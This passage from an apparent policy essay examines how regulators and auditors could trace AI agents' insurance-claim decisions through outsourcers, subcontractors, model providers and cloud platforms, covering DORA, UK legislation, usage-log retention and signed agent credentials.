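Suppose the vendor of our outsourcer's claims software is a designated supplier, and after a model change its agent wrongly refuses 2,000 claims. The software never goes down and answers every request within a second. A regulator could still argue that a service which produces wrong results has failed, particularly under DORA, which covers data integrity as well as availability. To find the cause, she would need the agent's logs, which she could probably demand, but somebody would first have to notice the refusals.

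A regulator has more difficulty justifying a demand for logs when the agent works well. The vendor could say that a count of correct decisions has nothing to do with resilience. The regulator can reasonably reply that she needs to know how much work the agents do to judge what would happen if they stopped, just as an insurer does when it writes an exit plan. A regulator concerned only with outages therefore has good reason to ask for the same figure that an auditor of delegation wants. She has less reason to ask which customers the agents refuse, or whether a person reviewed the refusals.

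The EU authorities have not yet gone this far. In July 2026 they issued a statement on the risks of the most capable AI models, focused on managing cyber risk. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* explains that the statement sets out what financial firms should do but imposes no new legal duties on the companies that supply the models.

Regulators can also reach an undesignated outsourcer through its clients. When a British insurer outsources an important function, its contract must give the regulator access to the outsourcer's premises and its data about the work. The regulator could use this access to ask how our outsourcer decides claims, without involving the Treasury. But each contract covers only that client's work, so the regulator would have to combine the rights in all 40 contracts to examine the outsourcer as a whole. Some of the 40 insurers may also be outside its jurisdiction.

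*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a clause that the UK government tabled in October 2026 for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models. The developer of a model used by an energy company, for example, could come within the law as a critical supplier. Smith objects that Parliament had little time to examine such broad powers, and that regulation may delay the release of foreign models on which Britain depends.

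In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed the lack of statutory powers to access models among the gaps in UK law. Inspectors with those powers could test what a model can do, such as how it responds to a sample claim, but they wouldn't learn how many real claims it had decided unless they could also see how the supplier's customers used it.

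### When the outsourcer passes work on

An inspector with full access to the outsourcer can still miss the next company in the chain. Suppose the outsourcer in our example passes half of its 420,000 agent decisions to a subcontractor that nobody inspects. An audit of the insurer and the outsourcer would find 80,000 decisions at the first and 210,000 at the second, or 58% of the 500,000 total. Auditing the insurer alone would find only 16%, but the wider audit would still miss the 42% passed to the subcontractor.

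If the outsourcer passes on a share *h* of its agent decisions, the audit finds

(*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*(1 − *h*)) / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*)

of the total. To find 90% of the decisions without a third inspection, the outsourcer would have to pass on no more than about 12% of its own. The next table shows what happens if the subcontractor and the company after it each pass on half of what they receive.

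| Companies that the inspector visits | Agent decisions found | Share of 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | 80,000 | 16% |
| Insurer and outsourcer | 290,000 | 58% |
| Insurer, outsourcer and subcontractor | 395,000 | 79% |
| The same three and the next company | 447,500 | 90% |

Regulators find half as many decisions on each extra visit as on the one before. The number falls faster if the outsourcer spreads the work. If ten subcontractors handled 21,000 claims each, visiting one would add only about four percentage points.

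The outsourcer's list of claims shows that 210,000 went to another company, so the inspector can report that agents decided between 290,000 and 500,000 claims. She can then make the outsourcer ask the subcontractor for the missing figure.

### What the model provider can see

All these agents may run on the same company's model. If so, an inspector at the model provider could in principle find traces of all 500,000 decisions, however many companies are in between. In their network analysis, Cen and colleagues define a company's descendants as all the organisations that depend on it, directly or through others. A large model provider has very many descendants, but its records mostly identify those with an account.

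The table shows what it would typically know about the claims agent, assuming that the software vendor buys access directly.

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The software vendor sent the request | Which outsourcer and which insurer it was for |
| Volume | The number of requests, the amount of text and the model version | How many claims those requests concerned |
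| Tool calls | The model asked to use a tool, such as one that pays a claim | Whether a person approved the payment, and whether it went through |
| Text of the request | Often the claim itself, perhaps with the insurer's name on a letter | Anything the provider has deleted |

The number of requests is a poor guide to the number of decisions. If the vendor's account shows 12.6 million requests in a year, the agent might have decided 420,000 claims using 30 requests each, or drafted 1.26 million letters using ten requests each without making any decisions.

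Tool calls are more informative, because a call to a payment tool suggests that the model does more than draft letters. But the call only requests the payment, and the vendor's program carries it out. If the program first shows the request to a claims handler, who rejects it, the provider may never find out. The vendor also names the tools, and "update record" could mean correcting an address or refusing a claim.

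Providers can get some idea of what customers use their models for by analyzing the text of requests. In its Economic Index report of September 2025, Anthropic used its own models to classify a sample of business customers' requests, and found that 77% followed what it called automation patterns, in which the customer hands over a task instead of working through it with the model. That figure includes tasks such as writing computer code, so it doesn't measure how often customers delegate decisions. A regulator could ask for a similar analysis of insurance work to get a rough idea of whether agents in the industry mostly draft, advise or decide, but an auditor couldn't use such a sample to determine what happened at one insurer.

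Large providers have commonly deleted the text of business customers' requests and answers within about 30 days, and some customers can arrange for the provider to keep none. With 30-day retention, an auditor who arrives at the end of the year could examine the text for about 34,500 of the 420,000 claims (30/365). The provider normally keeps billing records for longer, but those contain only the account and the volume.

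A rule that made providers keep all the text for years would help auditors, but it would also create a huge store of policyholders' medical records at a company they have never dealt with. Keeping only the time, model version, tool names and claim reference would be a sensible compromise, because an auditor could match the provider's records to the insurer's list of claims without seeing the files' contents.

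Many businesses buy models through a cloud platform instead. Amazon, for example, sells access to Anthropic's models on its Bedrock service and runs them on its own computers. Amazon is then the model provider in the sense used here, and an inspector who went to Anthropic might find no record of an individual claim. This makes designating cloud companies more useful, because regulators already oversee some of the companies that hold the usage records. Regulators would still need to treat access to models as one of the systemic services. An inspector who wanted every request to one developer's models might have to visit the developer and several cloud companies.

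If the outsourcer downloads an openly available model and runs it on its own machines, there is no outside model provider to inspect. If it rents the machines, the cloud company may know how many processors it used and for how long, but that is even less informative than the number of requests. Inspecting model providers would miss these agents, and a supplier that wanted to avoid inspection could switch to an openly available model.

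### Carrying the client's name down the chain

The usage records would be far more useful if they showed which client each request was for. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers for AI agents, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Their *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) suggested attaching an identifier to each instance of a system, such as a single session, so that those who deal with it can look up information about it. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues proposed adapting the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another. An agent would carry a digital credential showing who authorised it and what it may do.

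For our insurer, the process might work like this:

1. The insurer gives the outsourcer a signed digital credential with a client code and the tasks that agents may perform.
2. The outsourcer attaches the credential and a claim reference to each task it gives an agent.
3. The vendor's software forwards both with every request to the model.
4. The model provider checks the signature and records the code, the reference and the tool calls.

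An auditor could then ask the provider for every claim reference under the insurer's code. She would no longer have to guess how many requests make up a claim, because 30 requests with the same reference would count as one claim. She also wouldn't need a list of the companies in the chain, so the unknown subcontractor's decisions would appear too, if it passed on the credential.

The signature would prevent a supplier from inventing a client code, but not from leaving out the credential. A supplier that hides its agents has every reason to leave it out, so somebody has to reject requests without one. Finance has a precedent in the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that authorities introduced after the 2008 crisis to identify the companies on each side of a financial contract. Since 2018, EU investment firms have had to refuse to trade for a company that should have a code but lacks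 one, which gives companies that want to trade a strong reason to get one.

A model provider couldn't apply such a rule to everyone, because most requests involve no client, and it can't easily tell whether a request comes from a claims agent or a student writing an essay. It could apply the rule to accounts that customers register for regulated financial work. The insurer could also make its payment system reject any instruction from an agent without a credential, though an agent using a claims handler's login would still get through.

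Confidentiality is easier to deal with. An outsourcer may not want a model provider to know who its clients are, especially if the provider sells competing services. The client code could be a random number that only the insurer and the regulator can match to a name. But the provider might still recognise the client from the text, and it could follow one client's business for years if the code never changed.

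The auditor would still have to take the purpose of a request partly on trust. A supplier could label a refusal as "document review", and the provider would record the label without checking it. An identifier also can't show whether a person made the final decision. The auditor would have to compare the provider's references with the insurer's list of outcomes and the vendor's timestamps for human approval.

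Even incomplete records could expose a false report. Suppose the outsourcer tells the insurer that agents handled 100,000 claims last year, but the provider's log has 310,000 different references under the insurer's code. The log proves that agents worked on at least 210,000 more claims than the outsourcer admitted, though not that they decided all of them, since the model may only have drafted a letter for some. If the log has 60,000 references, the inspector learns much less, because the other 40,000 claims, and any that the outsourcer didn't report, could have gone through another provider or a model on the outsourcer's own machines.
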